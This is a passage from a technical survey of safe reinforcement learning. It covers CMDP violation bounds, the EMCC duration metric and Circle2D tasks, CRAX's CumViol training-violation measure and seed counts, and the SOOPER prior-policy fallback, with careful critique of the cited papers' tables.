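In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He (2026) explain why a safety margin alone didn't give a strong bound. The older proofs show that the total margin covers the total error. Suppose the errors in four episodes could raise the cost by 10, 1, 1 and 1, and the margin is 4 in each episode. The margins add up to 16 and the errors to 13, so the weak violation is at most zero, but the first episode can still exceed the limit by 6.

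Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, combines a shrinking margin with the regularisation from 2024. They work out how fast each source of error fades and choose a margin that shrinks no faster than the slowest-fading error. From some episode onward, the margin covers the error in every episode, so violations stop accumulating. The strong violation is therefore constant up to logarithmic factors.

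The margin shrinks like 1/k^(1/6), so after a million episodes it is still a tenth of its original size. The agent gives up reward throughout, and its strong regret is of order K^(5/6). The proof also assumes that every early episode breaks the limit by the largest possible amount. The number of such episodes includes a factor of H⁹, which is almost two million for episodes of 5 steps.

In experiments with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, FlexDOME kept its violation near zero in every episode, while two older Lagrangian methods oscillated. However, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious, so the runs are weak evidence for the margin in the theorem. They are better evidence for regularisation, since the oscillations returned when the researchers removed it.

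The table compares the strong guarantees. The last column gives what the designer has to know about safe behaviour apart from the limit.

| Algorithm | Strong violation | Strong regret | Episodes needed to cut guaranteed average violation tenfold | Required knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | √K | √K | 100 times as many | None |
| OptPess-LP (2021) | 0 | √K | Already zero | A strictly safe policy |
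| OptAug-CMDP (2023) | √K | √K | 100 times as many | A strictly safe policy and its slack |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | About 10¹⁴ times as many | The slack of some safe policy |
| CPD-PO (2024) | √K | √K | 100 times as many | The largest possible slack |
| FlexDOME (2026) | Nearly constant | K^(5/6) | About 10 times as many | The slack of some safe policy |

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also covers constraints that change adversarially, and Zuo and colleagues list its strong bounds as order √K. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that after t updates, the gap to the optimum shrinks like 1/t. The squared violation is at most a multiple of that gap plus a small error, so the latest policy's violation shrinks like 1/√t.

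The signed sum is still used. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, where the algorithm plans with a slightly looser limit, from strict feasibility, where it plans with a tighter one. It measures regret in the weak form in both cases.

### From tables of states to neural networks

Even "zero violation" refers to expected cost, so a policy whose average cost meets the limit adds nothing to the strong violation, though some of its episodes may far exceed the limit.

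The proofs also rely on counts of how often the agent has taken each action in each state. These counts determine how uncertain its estimates are. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent can't explore an unknown CMDP without violations unless it starts with a safe policy.

The size of the table determines when a bound becomes informative. For OptCMDP, the main term is √(S × N × H⁴ × K), where N is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. No agent can exceed the limit by more than H per episode, so the bound is informative only when K is greater than about S × N × H². With 5 steps per episode and 20 states, any of which can follow any other, that is 10,000 episodes.

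A robot with ten sensor readings, each rounded to one of ten levels, has 10¹⁰ possible states. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the bound becomes informative only after at least 10¹⁶ episodes, while the Point robot in the 2019 Safety Gym experiments trained for 10,000 episodes.

Neural networks don't need the table because they generalise from one state to similar ones, but the proofs don't cover this. The 2024 regularised method, for example, updates the action probabilities in each state separately. When a network changes its behaviour in one state, it also changes it in others, so the distance used in the proof may not shrink. The theorems therefore don't bound the violations of algorithms that use neural networks, such as PPO-Lagrangian.

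Liu and colleagues mention an earlier result, with violation of order √K, for large problems whose states are described by a fixed set of features. Zuo and colleagues class that kind of analysis as one that lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. Both Müller papers leave extending their strong bounds to function approximation, which includes neural networks, for future work. The 2026 SOOPER algorithm has a guarantee for continuous control, but uses a different approach.

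## Circle2D and the length of a violation, 2024

The regret proofs and the Safety Gym cost rate both use total cost, which doesn't depend on how the unsafe steps are spread over time. Suppose two robots each spend 40 steps of every 1,000-step episode in a forbidden area. One enters once and stays for all 40 steps, while the other clips the edge ten times for 4 steps each. Both have an episodic cost of 40 and a cost rate of 0.04.

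Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that equal totals like these can hide different dangers. If the forbidden area is hot, for example, a motor might survive ten short visits with time to cool in between but fail during one long one. They propose Expected Maximum Consecutive Cost steps (EMCC), which measures the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps, and Circle2D, a set of small tasks for testing it.

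### From one episode to one number

To calculate EMCC, Eckel and colleagues find the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps in each episode and divide it by the episode's length. For a 50-step episode with unsafe runs of 3, 10 and 6 steps, the result is 10/50, or 0.2.

Algorithms collect experience in batches, called rollouts, which contain one or more episodes. Each rollout gets the highest value among its episodes:

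MCC = max over the rollout's episodes of (longest unsafe run / episode length)

Eckel and colleagues then divide training into thirds and average the highest rollout values in each third, using the top 10% in the published results. If a third contains 100 rollouts, and the ten highest values are five of 0.6 and five of 0.4, its EMCC is 0.5. This means that in the worst tenth of rollouts, the longest unsafe stretch lasted half an episode on average.

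The split into thirds fixes a fault that Ray and colleagues conceded in the cost rate, because a long safe period at the end no longer averages out a dangerous start. Averaging only the worst tenth of rollouts keeps rare, severe violations visible, but it ignores the other 90%, so an agent that stays unsafe for a long time in a tenth of its rollouts can score the same as one that does so in every rollout.

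### A disc with one safe way in

In Circle2D, the agent moves around a plane and has to reach the centre of a disc with a radius of 10. Every step inside the disc has a cost, except in a corridor that enters from the left. The agent starts on the right, so the direct route is unsafe and the safe route goes around the disc to the corridor. Two of the four levels, 2 and 3, also have safe pockets cut into the disc, where a cautious agent can settle without finding the corridor. By default, the agent can drive straight through the disc without ending the episode. The cost limit is 5.

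Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO learn from fresh batches of experience, as they did in the Safety Gym experiments. The other three build on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which stores and reuses past experience. SAC-Lagrangian adds a Lagrange multiplier. SAC-LB instead uses a log barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as cost nears the limit. WCSAC applies the limit to the average cost of the worst outcomes, which in this study were the worst half, so it should be more cautious than an algorithm that constrains the overall average.

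Each algorithm trained for 1 million steps per Circle2D task, with three seeds. The result tables contain averages over the seeds and no measure of spread, so small differences between algorithms mean little.

On level 0, only SAC-Lagrangian and SAC-LB had runs that ended in the corridor. On level 1, only SAC-LB reached it within the cost limit, and on levels 2 and 3 no algorithm did.

### Equal cost rates, longer stays

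These are the results for level 3. The final cost is the average over 100 test episodes after training.

| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, second third | EMCC, last third | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0 |
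| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11, meaning about 11% of steps were unsafe. But in the last third of training, the longest unsafe stretches in CPO's worst rollouts averaged a fifth of an episode, while WCSAC's averaged half. Episodes seem to last about 50 steps, since TRPO-Lagrangian's final policy had 9 unsafe steps per episode and an EMCC of about 0.19. If so, the stretches lasted roughly 10 steps for CPO and 25 for WCSAC.

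The ranking is reversed for the final policies. WCSAC's final policy had almost no cost, while the cost of CPO's exceeded the limit of 5. A buyer who never sees the training should prefer WCSAC, but someone who owns the training site might prefer CPO. The contrast is even sharper for SAC-LB. Its final policy had no unsafe steps, but in the last third of training, the unsafe stretches in its worst rollouts averaged more than half an episode.

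Eckel and colleagues also ran the algorithms on three *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks for 10 million steps each. One was SafetyPointCircle1, the Circle task with the Point robot, which has to stay between two parallel boundaries while it drives around the circle. Here the cost rate and EMCC rank TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian in opposite order:

| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, second third | EMCC, last third | Final cost |
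|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 74.73 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 182.4 |

SAC-Lagrangian took almost twice as many unsafe steps as TRPO-Lagrangian, about 3.3 million against 1.7 million, and earned much more reward. In the final tests, more than a third of its steps were unsafe (182 of 500), although its longest unsafe stretches late in training averaged only a fifth of an episode. It was probably driving around the circle and crossing the boundaries on every lap. TRPO-Lagrangian earned little reward and stayed out of bounds for longer at a time.

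SAC-Lagrangian has the better EMCC here, but it isn't obviously safer. Near a heat source, one long stay may well be worse than several short ones. At the edge of a road, though, each crossing is another chance of being hit, so the agent that crosses constantly is in more danger. The gap is larger on SafetyPointGoal1, where CPO had a cost rate of 0.01 and SAC-Lagrangian 0.06, but CPO's EMCC was 1.8 to 2.7 times as high, depending on the third. An operator would need a strong reason to avoid long violations before accepting about six times as many unsafe steps from SAC-Lagrangian.

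### Rollouts of different sizes

Some of these differences may come from how the algorithms collect data. On Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO gather ten episodes per rollout, while the three SAC methods gather one. EMCC takes the maximum within each rollout, so it compares the worst of ten episodes with a single episode.

The number of episodes per rollout can change EMCC a lot even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose 2% of an agent's episodes contain one unbroken unsafe stretch lasting half the episode, and the other 98% are completely safe. With one episode per rollout, the worst tenth of rollouts includes the bad 2% and another 8% with a value of zero, so EMCC is 0.1. With ten episodes per rollout, about 18% of rollouts contain a bad episode, so the worst tenth all do, and EMCC is 0.5.

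This strengthens the first contrast, because CPO got a lower EMCC than WCSAC despite the handicap, but it weakens the second. On SafetyPointCircle1, the fresh-batch methods gathered 20 episodes per rollout, so some of TRPO-Lagrangian's higher score may reflect its batch size. Taking the maximum over the same number of episodes for every algorithm would remove the problem.

### Episodes that end early

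Episodic cost has a separate fault in tasks where an episode can end early. One such task is SafetyHopperVelocity, which sets a speed limit for a simulated hopping robot. An agent that breaks the speed limit on every step but falls after 25 steps has an episodic cost of 25, which meets the usual cost limit. If the same agent learned to stay upright for 1,000 steps without slowing down, its episodic cost would be 1,000, although it would break the speed limit just as often per step.

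Agents can learn to exploit early termination. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examines a simulated pendulum that incurs costs as it moves. When episodes could end early, a new local optimum appeared in which the pendulum ended the episode to avoid further costs. The paper suggests adding a penalty for ending the episode or a bonus for every step survived. A Lagrangian agent has a similar incentive to fall over, since every additional step may bring another penalty.

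EMCC divides the length of each run of violations by the length of its episode, so the hopper that speeds for 25 steps and then falls gets the maximum value of 1. Its cost rate is also 1, because that measure divides cost by steps. Early termination therefore mainly distorts episodic cost, which papers plot and compare with the cost limit.

Eckel and colleagues compare TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-LB during the first third of hopper training. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost curve but much shorter episodes. Its EMCC was 0.85, compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB, so they conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely at first. Their warning about cost curves is sound, but the comparison is weak evidence that SAC-LB explored more safely, because the gap is small for three seeds and TRPO-Lagrangian was again disadvantaged by its larger rollouts.

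Dividing by episode length can mislead in the other direction. An episode that ends after 10 steps, 9 of them unsafe in a row, gets 0.9, while a 1,000-step episode with an unsafe stretch of 400 steps gets 0.4. If harm builds up with time, the second episode is far worse.

### Claims that the tables don't support

Some of the paper's general statements don't match its numbers.

Eckel and colleagues describe a consistent fall in EMCC over training for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Of the 14 series (two methods on seven tasks), 11 end lower than they start, one by only 0.01. In the other three, EMCC rose. On Circle2D level 0, it went from 0.68 to 0.69 for TRPO-Lagrangian and from 0.56 to 0.63 for CPO, and on SafetyPointGoal1 it went from 0.34 to 0.39 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Most of the evidence still supports the idea that these methods are most dangerous early in training.

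They also write that SAC-Lagrangian "often exhibits the highest cost return at evaluation" while having the lowest or nearly the lowest EMCC throughout. But SAC-Lagrangian had the highest final cost on only one of the seven tasks, SafetyPointCircle1. On Circle2D level 1 it had the highest EMCC of all five algorithms in every third, as they note a few sentences earlier. On the hopper it had the highest EMCC in the last two thirds, reaching 0.97.

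Another passage describes a pattern in which methods that reuse experience have lower final costs but higher EMCC than fresh-batch methods, and gives SafetyPointCircle1 as an example. The Circle2D level 3 results fit this pattern, at least in the later stages of training. On SafetyPointCircle1, however, all three SAC methods had higher final costs than both TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, so the part of the pattern about lower final costs does not hold there.

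These errors don't affect the definition of EMCC or the comparison between CPO and WCSAC, but readers should draw conclusions about families of algorithms from the tables, not the prose.

### An agent that cuts straight through

TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the disc, yet it was the safest of the five algorithms by EMCC, with the lowest value in the second and last thirds of training on Circle2D levels 1, 2 and 3.

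On levels 2 and 3, its final policy had an average cost of 9 per episode, nearly twice the limit, and the worst half of its test episodes also averaged 9. These averages can be equal only if every episode has the same cost, so the agent crossed the disc in the same way each time. Its cost rate on level 3 was 0.21, almost double CPO's. But every crossing was equally short, so the longest unsafe run stayed near a fifth of an episode.

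The agents that explored got worse scores. CPO, for instance, spent time around the edge of the disc. An agent that has stopped searching for the safe corridor can therefore have a better EMCC than one that is still searching.

Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and say that a low, steady EMCC with a constant cost above the limit indicates that the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy. A reader with both figures can spot this, but EMCC alone can't rank algorithms. The cost rate would have flagged TRPO-Lagrangian immediately.

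An agent can also lower its EMCC by interrupting its violations. Suppose one agent stays in a forbidden area for 400 consecutive steps of a 1,000-step episode, and another makes ten stays of 40 steps with one safe step between them. Both take 400 unsafe steps, but the first has an EMCC of 0.4 and the second 0.04, even though one safe step is hardly enough time for anything to cool down.

A rolling window avoids this. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PeakRisk, the highest share of unsafe steps in any window of 1,000 consecutive steps. If the surrounding steps are safe, both agents get a PeakRisk of 0.4. A third agent that spreads 400 single unsafe steps evenly over the window also gets 0.4, so the original objection that brief touches and long stays look alike applies again. A shorter window would separate them better, but choosing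 one requires deciding how long a stretch is dangerous. The paper studies environments that change during a run, and it reports the violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after each change and again between steps 3,000 and 5,000, which separates the shock of a change from a lasting failure to adapt.

### How bad each step was

EMCC uses the length of a run of unsafe steps as a proxy for severity, but two runs of equal length can do very different amounts of damage. A robot that presses slightly too hard on a shelf for ten steps gets the same value as one that crushes it for ten steps, because each unsafe step has a cost of 1 in these benchmarks.

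Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, address this for trained robots that follow instructions. They note that a yes-or-no test with a force limit of 200 newtons treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500. Their Violation Severity Index divides the excess over the limit by a fixed scale and caps the result at 1. For contact forces the scale is also 200 newtons, so 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5, and 400 or more scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation, or 0 if it has none, and the index is the average over all episodes. The index does not measure duration, so a single step at 300 newtons scores the same as a whole episode at 300.

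*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the duration and severity of a violation separately. It tracks simulated patients' blood lactate against a safety threshold of 4 millimoles per litre, and reports the total time at or above the threshold, the percentage of time below it, the peak, and the excess integrated over time. Suppose one patient stays at 5 for six hours and another at 10 for one hour. The integrated excess is 6 for both, since (5 − 4) × 6 and (10 − 4) × 1 are equal, so the duration and peak are needed to tell the two cases apart.

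*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) combines depth and time differently, in a task where a cart balances a pole. It averages, over all steps of an episode, how far the pole leans beyond a safety margin, and separately reports the share of episodes in which the pole ever leans more than 9 degrees. A brief deep lean and a long shallow one can have the same average, as with the integrated lactate excess.

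*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also addresses the choice between limiting a total and limiting every step, which Zhang and colleagues based on the kind of harm. For a simulated walking body, the paper treats too much torque on a joint as a sign that the current gait is deteriorating, rather than as use of a fixed allowance. Low torque early in a walk doesn't make it safe to overload a knee later.

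The same paper uses a violation-depth profile, a curve that shows how much of the time the agent has already accumulated at least a given cost. The area under the curve is the total cost. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode and one with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten can therefore have equal areas, but the second policy's curve extends ten times as far.

How long a violation lasts matters across training as well as within an episode. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) measure how quickly an algorithm returns to the cost limit after exceeding it (time-to-safety) and how often it exceeds the limit during training. An agent could have only short unsafe runs in each episode, and so a low EMCC, while its policies stay over the limit for hundreds of updates. TRPO-Lagrangian did this on Circle2D, and on levels 2 and 3 its final policy was still over the limit.

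## CRAX and violations that vanish by the end of training, 2026

Tristan Tomilin and three colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology published the *CRAX* benchmark in June 2026. Its main table ranks algorithms by their results at the end of training, and an appendix reports how far some of them exceeded the safety limit during training.

### Eight tasks on a graphics processor

CRAX runs a version of the MuJoCo simulator on a graphics processor, which can simulate thousands of copies of a task at once. On a goal task with a Point robot, it reached about 300,000 steps per second, while *Safety-Gymnasium* reached about 3,000 on the same machine. Every main run in CRAX lasts 500 million steps, 50 times as long as the Point and Car runs in the 2019 Safety Gym experiments. At the speeds measured on the goal task, simulating that many steps takes under half an hour in CRAX and would take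 nearly two days in *Safety-Gymnasium*.

In three of the eight tasks, the Point robot drives to goals among hazards (Point Goal), pushes a block to a goal (Point Push) or circles a point without leaving a strip (Point Circle). A humanoid has to run without breaking a speed limit (Humanoid Velocity) or move forward while crouching under a low ceiling (Humanoid Height). In Walker Pathway, a pair of legs has to walk without stepping into hazards. In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. In Reacher Reach, an arm with two joints has to reach a target without crossing hazards.

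Each task has three levels. The spider has to keep two feet up at level 1, three at level 2 and four at level 3. The humanoid's speed limit is 75% of its level 1 value at level 2 and 50% at level 3.

The cost limit is 25 in every task, but episodes last from 200 steps (the arm) to 2,000 (the speed limit, pushing and pathway tasks). If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the limit allows one unsafe step in eight for the arm and one in 80 for the running humanoid. In some tasks, the cost also depends on the severity of the violation. In Walker Pathway, it grows with the square of how deep a foot is inside a hazard, and a fall has a cost of 5. In the ceiling task, it increases as the humanoid's centre of mass rises further above the permitted height. Episodic cost in these tasks therefore partly reflects severity, unlike in Safety Gym, where every unsafe step has a cost of 1.

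Tomilin and colleagues compare plain PPO with seven methods that take cost into account:

- PPO-Cost subtracts the cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 1.
- PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID adjust a Lagrange multiplier, the second with the extra terms from 2020.
- PPO-Sauté lets the agent observe how much of its cost allowance is left and replaces the reward with a penalty once the allowance is gone.
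- P3O raises a penalty weight whenever the limit is exceeded and lowers it otherwise.
- FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy, with a limit on expected cost.
- CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost, depending on whether the policy is over the limit.

### Which final policies are safe

CRAX counts a policy as safe if its average episodic cost is below 25. An algorithm wins a task if it earns the highest reward among the algorithms with safe policies. The counts below apply these rules to the full results, which cover eight tasks at each level, 24 in all.

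| Algorithm | Wins | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Safe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 (13%) |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 (50%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 (96%) |
| PPO-PID | 1 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 (79%) |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 (25%) |
| P3O | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 (71%) |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 (83%) |
| CRPO | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 (58%) |

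PPO-Lagrangian is the safest method at the end of training, but it wins only two tasks because its reward is often low. P3O and FOCOPS together win 14 of the 24 tasks. These counts treat a rounded cost of 25.0 as unsafe. That rule affects two of CRPO's results and decides the winner on the hardest arm task, where FOCOPS wins although CRPO earned more reward.

The strict cut-off of 25 makes some differences look larger than they are. PPO-PID fails four tasks at level 2 with costs of 25.2, 25.3, 26.1 and 26.5. With a tolerance of 10%, both it and PPO-Lagrangian would pass all 24. The cut-off therefore separates methods that target a cost just below the limit from methods that target the limit itself, although the difference in danger between them is tiny.

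PPO ignores cost completely, yet its final policy stayed below the limit in three cases: Walker Pathway at level 1 (a cost of 15.0) and level 2 (21.8), and Humanoid Height at level 1 (20.2). Passing in these cases therefore doesn't show that an algorithm controls cost. Both of PPO's wins come from them.

Other agents pass as safe but hardly learned the task. FOCOPS is safe on Spider Lift at level 1, with a cost of 1.6, but its reward is only 0.4, compared with 15.5 for PPO-Lagrangian. The win column excludes such agents, but the safe column counts them in full. The 2019 Doggo agents similarly had low cost rates because they barely moved.

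Which method wins also depends on tuning. FOCOPS wins Point Push at level 1 with a reward of 64.3, while PPO-Lagrangian gets 26.6. In a separate search over settings, the researchers tightened the clip, which restricts how far an update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O then all earned between 81 and 82 on that task, after only 300 million steps. Final cost barely changed. For PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS, it stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Point Goal and Point Push in all but one setting. Keeping final cost near the limit seems to be the easy part of the problem, at least for these methods, since they do it whether or not they learn the task well.

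### What the appendix adds

If most constrained methods end near the limit, the interesting differences in safety have to lie earlier. Two further measures address this. Reward efficiency captures how quickly an algorithm learns to earn reward. CumViol is the average excess cost over training, expressed as a share of the limit. Write Cₙ for the episodic cost at the nth of N measurements:

CumViol = (1/N) × Σₙ max(0, Cₙ − d) / d

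If four measurements give costs of 15, 25, 35 and 75, the excess costs over the limit of 25 are 0, 0, 10 and 50. These average 15, so CumViol is 15/25, or 0.6. An agent whose episodic cost is 50 throughout has a CumViol of 1.

CumViol is the strong violation from the regret proofs, computed from measured costs and divided by N and by the limit. Unlike the undivided sum that Stooke and colleagues used, it can be compared across runs of different lengths, but as with the cost rate, later safe training dilutes early violations. With a limit of 25, an agent with a cost of 275 for the first 50 million steps and below 25 for the other 450 million has a CumViol of 1. If it trains safely for another 500 million steps, its CumViol drops to 0.5, although the name suggests a running total.

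Small CumViol values can also represent many safety violations. A run of 500 million steps contains 250,000 episodes of 2,000 steps. With a cost limit of 25 per episode, a CumViol of 0.1 corresponds to a total excess cost of 625,000. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, that is 625,000 unsafe steps beyond the number permitted.

Ray and colleagues argued against measures that, like CumViol, ignore cost below the limit. But in the same paper, when explaining why they prefer constraints to weighing several objectives, they write that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, below which reducing the value further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This supports CumViol if the cost limit marks that point.

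Tomilin and colleagues report both measures for PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS at level 1. P3O learned fast and has the most wins in the benchmark, but it also had the highest CumViol on every task except Point Circle. An engineer training a real robot would want to know about these violations because they occur during training.

P3O's settings suggest one reason for the early violations. Its penalty weight starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% each time the policy is over the limit, so it takes 49 increases in a row to pass 1, the weight PPO-Cost uses from the first step. Meanwhile, the agent can pursue reward almost as if there were no cost. The researchers also tried starting weights ten times higher and ten times lower, but they report only final reward and final cost. The final costs on Point Goal were 24.4, 25.2 and 25.0, which don't show whether a heavier initial penalty would have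 prevented early violations.

PPO-PID had a lower CumViol than PPO-Lagrangian wherever either violated the limit, which supports the 2020 claim that the added terms shorten the overshoot.

Humanoid Velocity shows the gap between training and final results most clearly. These are the final results at level 1:

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost | Above the limit during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
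| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPO-PID | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes |
| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four methods finish comfortably within the cost limit. Three exceeded it during training, and the fourth hardly learned to run. PPO-Lagrangian's final reward and cost are marginally better than PPO-PID's, but PPO-PID has the better CumViol. The difference in CumViol matters if the robot is trained on hardware, though either method would suit a buyer of the trained robot.

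As in the velocity tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium*, the multiplier starts low and has little effect until the agent speeds. Plain PPO ended with a cost of 1,153 on this task, so the agent could learn to speed a lot before the penalty grew large enough to counter it.

Two of the methods without a CumViol figure did not end safely. CRPO finished at 29.0 and PPO-Sauté at 480.5. Violations therefore vanish by the end of training for the four methods in the appendix, but not for every method in the benchmark.

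The amount of overshoot depends on the implementation as well as the algorithm. To check their simulator, the researchers trained PPO-Lagrangian on the same speed-limit task for a four-legged Ant robot in both CRAX and *Safety-Gymnasium*, for 2 million steps with ten seeds each. Both versions reached a reward of nearly 3,000, with cost oscillating around 25. But the CRAX version exceeded the limit by less, and it learned in about 1 million steps instead of 1.9 million. The cause could be the simulators' different handling of contact or the different networks in the two versions of PPO. Training measures from different code bases are therefore not directly comparable.

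*CRAX* reports its training measure only in the appendices, for half of the algorithms and a third of the levels. The paper states in its related-work section that agents need to meet safety requirements "during learning and deployment", but its main ranking covers only the end of learning. Unlike *Safety-Gymnasium*, *CRAX* does give a formula for the training measure and a result for each task.

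### Test episodes or the agent's own

CumViol also depends on which episodes supply the costs, and the CRAX appendices are inconsistent on this. The definition of CumViol refers to evaluated episodic cost, which suggests separate test episodes, 128 at a time. The appendix on settings states that reported costs are sums over training episodes, logged every million steps. Only the second reading comes close to the measure Ray and colleagues had asked for, which covers all the agent's actual experience. *SafeDreamer* explicitly calculates its cost rate from costs incurred in training, not evaluation.

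The choice between periodic tests and the training record hardly matters for a long, steady violation. If the humanoid exceeds the speed limit for 20 million steps, the violation will appear in about 20 rounds of tests and in the training record. The finding on Humanoid Velocity would probably hold with either measurement.

The two readings come apart in other situations.

Tests that switch off the agent's random exploration can understate its cost during training, which may explain part of the gap that Yang and colleagues saw between training and test costs. Keeping the randomness in the tests removes this source of the gap.

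The settings imply that each CRAX update uses about 262,000 steps, 128 from each of 2,048 parallel copies of the task. A run therefore produces about 1,900 policies, and testing every million steps evaluates only about one in four. A spike in violations that lasts for two updates is either missed because it falls between tests or counted as though it had lasted a million steps because it coincides with one. These errors roughly cancel over many runs, but they make any single run's figure unreliable.

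At 128 steps per update, a training episode of 1,000 steps spans about eight updates, and one of 2,000 steps spans about 16. A sharp jump in one policy's cost is therefore blended with the costs of the policies before and after it. A test episode is cleaner for judging a policy, but training episodes are the ones to use for counting damage because they record what the robot actually did.

CumViol adds up positive excesses and drops negative ones, so random error raises it. Suppose a policy's true average cost is exactly at the limit of 25 and the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 40. The average over 128 test episodes then has a standard error of about 3.5 and an expected positive excess of about 1.4, which gives a CumViol of 0.06 even though the policy meets the limit. With 1,000 training episodes per measurement, CumViol falls to 0.02. Sampling error alone therefore gives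 a method whose true average cost is at the limit a worse score than one that stays at 15, and the difference grows as the number of test episodes falls.

Summing the cost of each training step as the agent takes it would avoid all of these problems except the noise near the limit. Also reporting the cost rate would help with that noise.

### How many seeds

A random seed sets the network's starting weights and the random events in training, and runs with different seeds can turn out very differently. To check how many runs they needed, Tomilin and colleagues measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the average. It was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With three seeds, an average of 100 therefore has an interval of roughly 60 to 140.

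CRAX uses ten seeds, for which the usual formula for such intervals would give a half-width of roughly 12% if the spread between runs is the same. The results for the harder levels may come from fewer seeds. The first version of the paper used five, and nearly all of its level 2 and level 3 figures reappear unchanged in the revision, so the researchers probably reran only level 1.

The three-seed figure applies to much of the older evidence on training-time violations. The percentages come from CRAX's tasks and won't carry over exactly, but they give a rough idea of which older results are reliable. The 2019 Safety Gym experiments used three seeds and averaged results over 18 environments, which would shrink a 40% interval to about 9% if the errors were independent. CPO's normalised cost rate of 0.646 was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method, so that difference looks reliable.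 The difference between PPO-Lagrangian (0.245) and TRPO-Lagrangian (0.265) is within the noise.

Circle2D also used three seeds, and its tables report each task separately, so errors don't average out across tasks. On level 3, the EMCC of the longest unsafe stretches late in training was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC. With an error of 40% either way, the ranges are 0.12 to 0.28 and 0.30 to 0.70, which do not quite overlap. The CRAX search over settings also used three seeds, but its jump in reward from about 30 to 80 is large enough to trust.

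A narrow interval around the average can hide one dangerous run. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also trains each method with ten seeds, reports the lowest share of safe episodes in any single seed and the largest violation in any of the 10,000 test episodes per method. These figures are more likely to reveal a bad run than the average cost in CRAX's tables. But the paper uses periodic tests to choose one saved policy from each run and scores only that policy, so its results reflect what happened during training even less than CRAX's do.

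*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, sets a much higher standard of at least 100 seeds for each pairing of algorithm and task. It finds that bootstrapped confidence intervals, which researchers calculate by resampling their own results, too often miss the true value when there are few seeds. It estimates that reliable intervals would take 20 to 50 times more computing. For 100 runs of one algorithm on all eight tasks at one level, simulation would take about 15 days on a single graphics processor at CRAX's top speed, and more than four years at the speed measured for *Safety-Gymnasium*.

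## SOOPER and safety in every training episode, 2026

CumViol and the other training measures add up how often, or how far, an agent exceeds the cost limit while it learns. A designer with one expensive robot would rather keep every training episode within the limit, for a total of zero. Theorists had shown that an agent can do this in small CMDPs if it starts with a known safe policy. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to robots with continuous sensor readings and large neural networks in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. They report that their algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), stayed within the limit throughout training, in simulation and on a real race car.

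The claim covers only training after the agent has acquired a cautious policy from elsewhere. How much this limit matters depends on where that policy came from.

### When the prior policy takes over

SOOPER starts with a prior policy, which designers obtain from stored data or a simulator. The prior policy is safe but earns little reward. A second policy, which is still learning, proposes the actions. Before the robot carries out a proposal, the algorithm forecasts how much more cost the episode would bring if the robot took that action and then let the prior policy drive. The robot takes the action only if:

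cost so far + γᵗ × forecast < d

Here t is the current step and γ is the discount factor, which also applies to the cost so far. If the sum reaches the limit d, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

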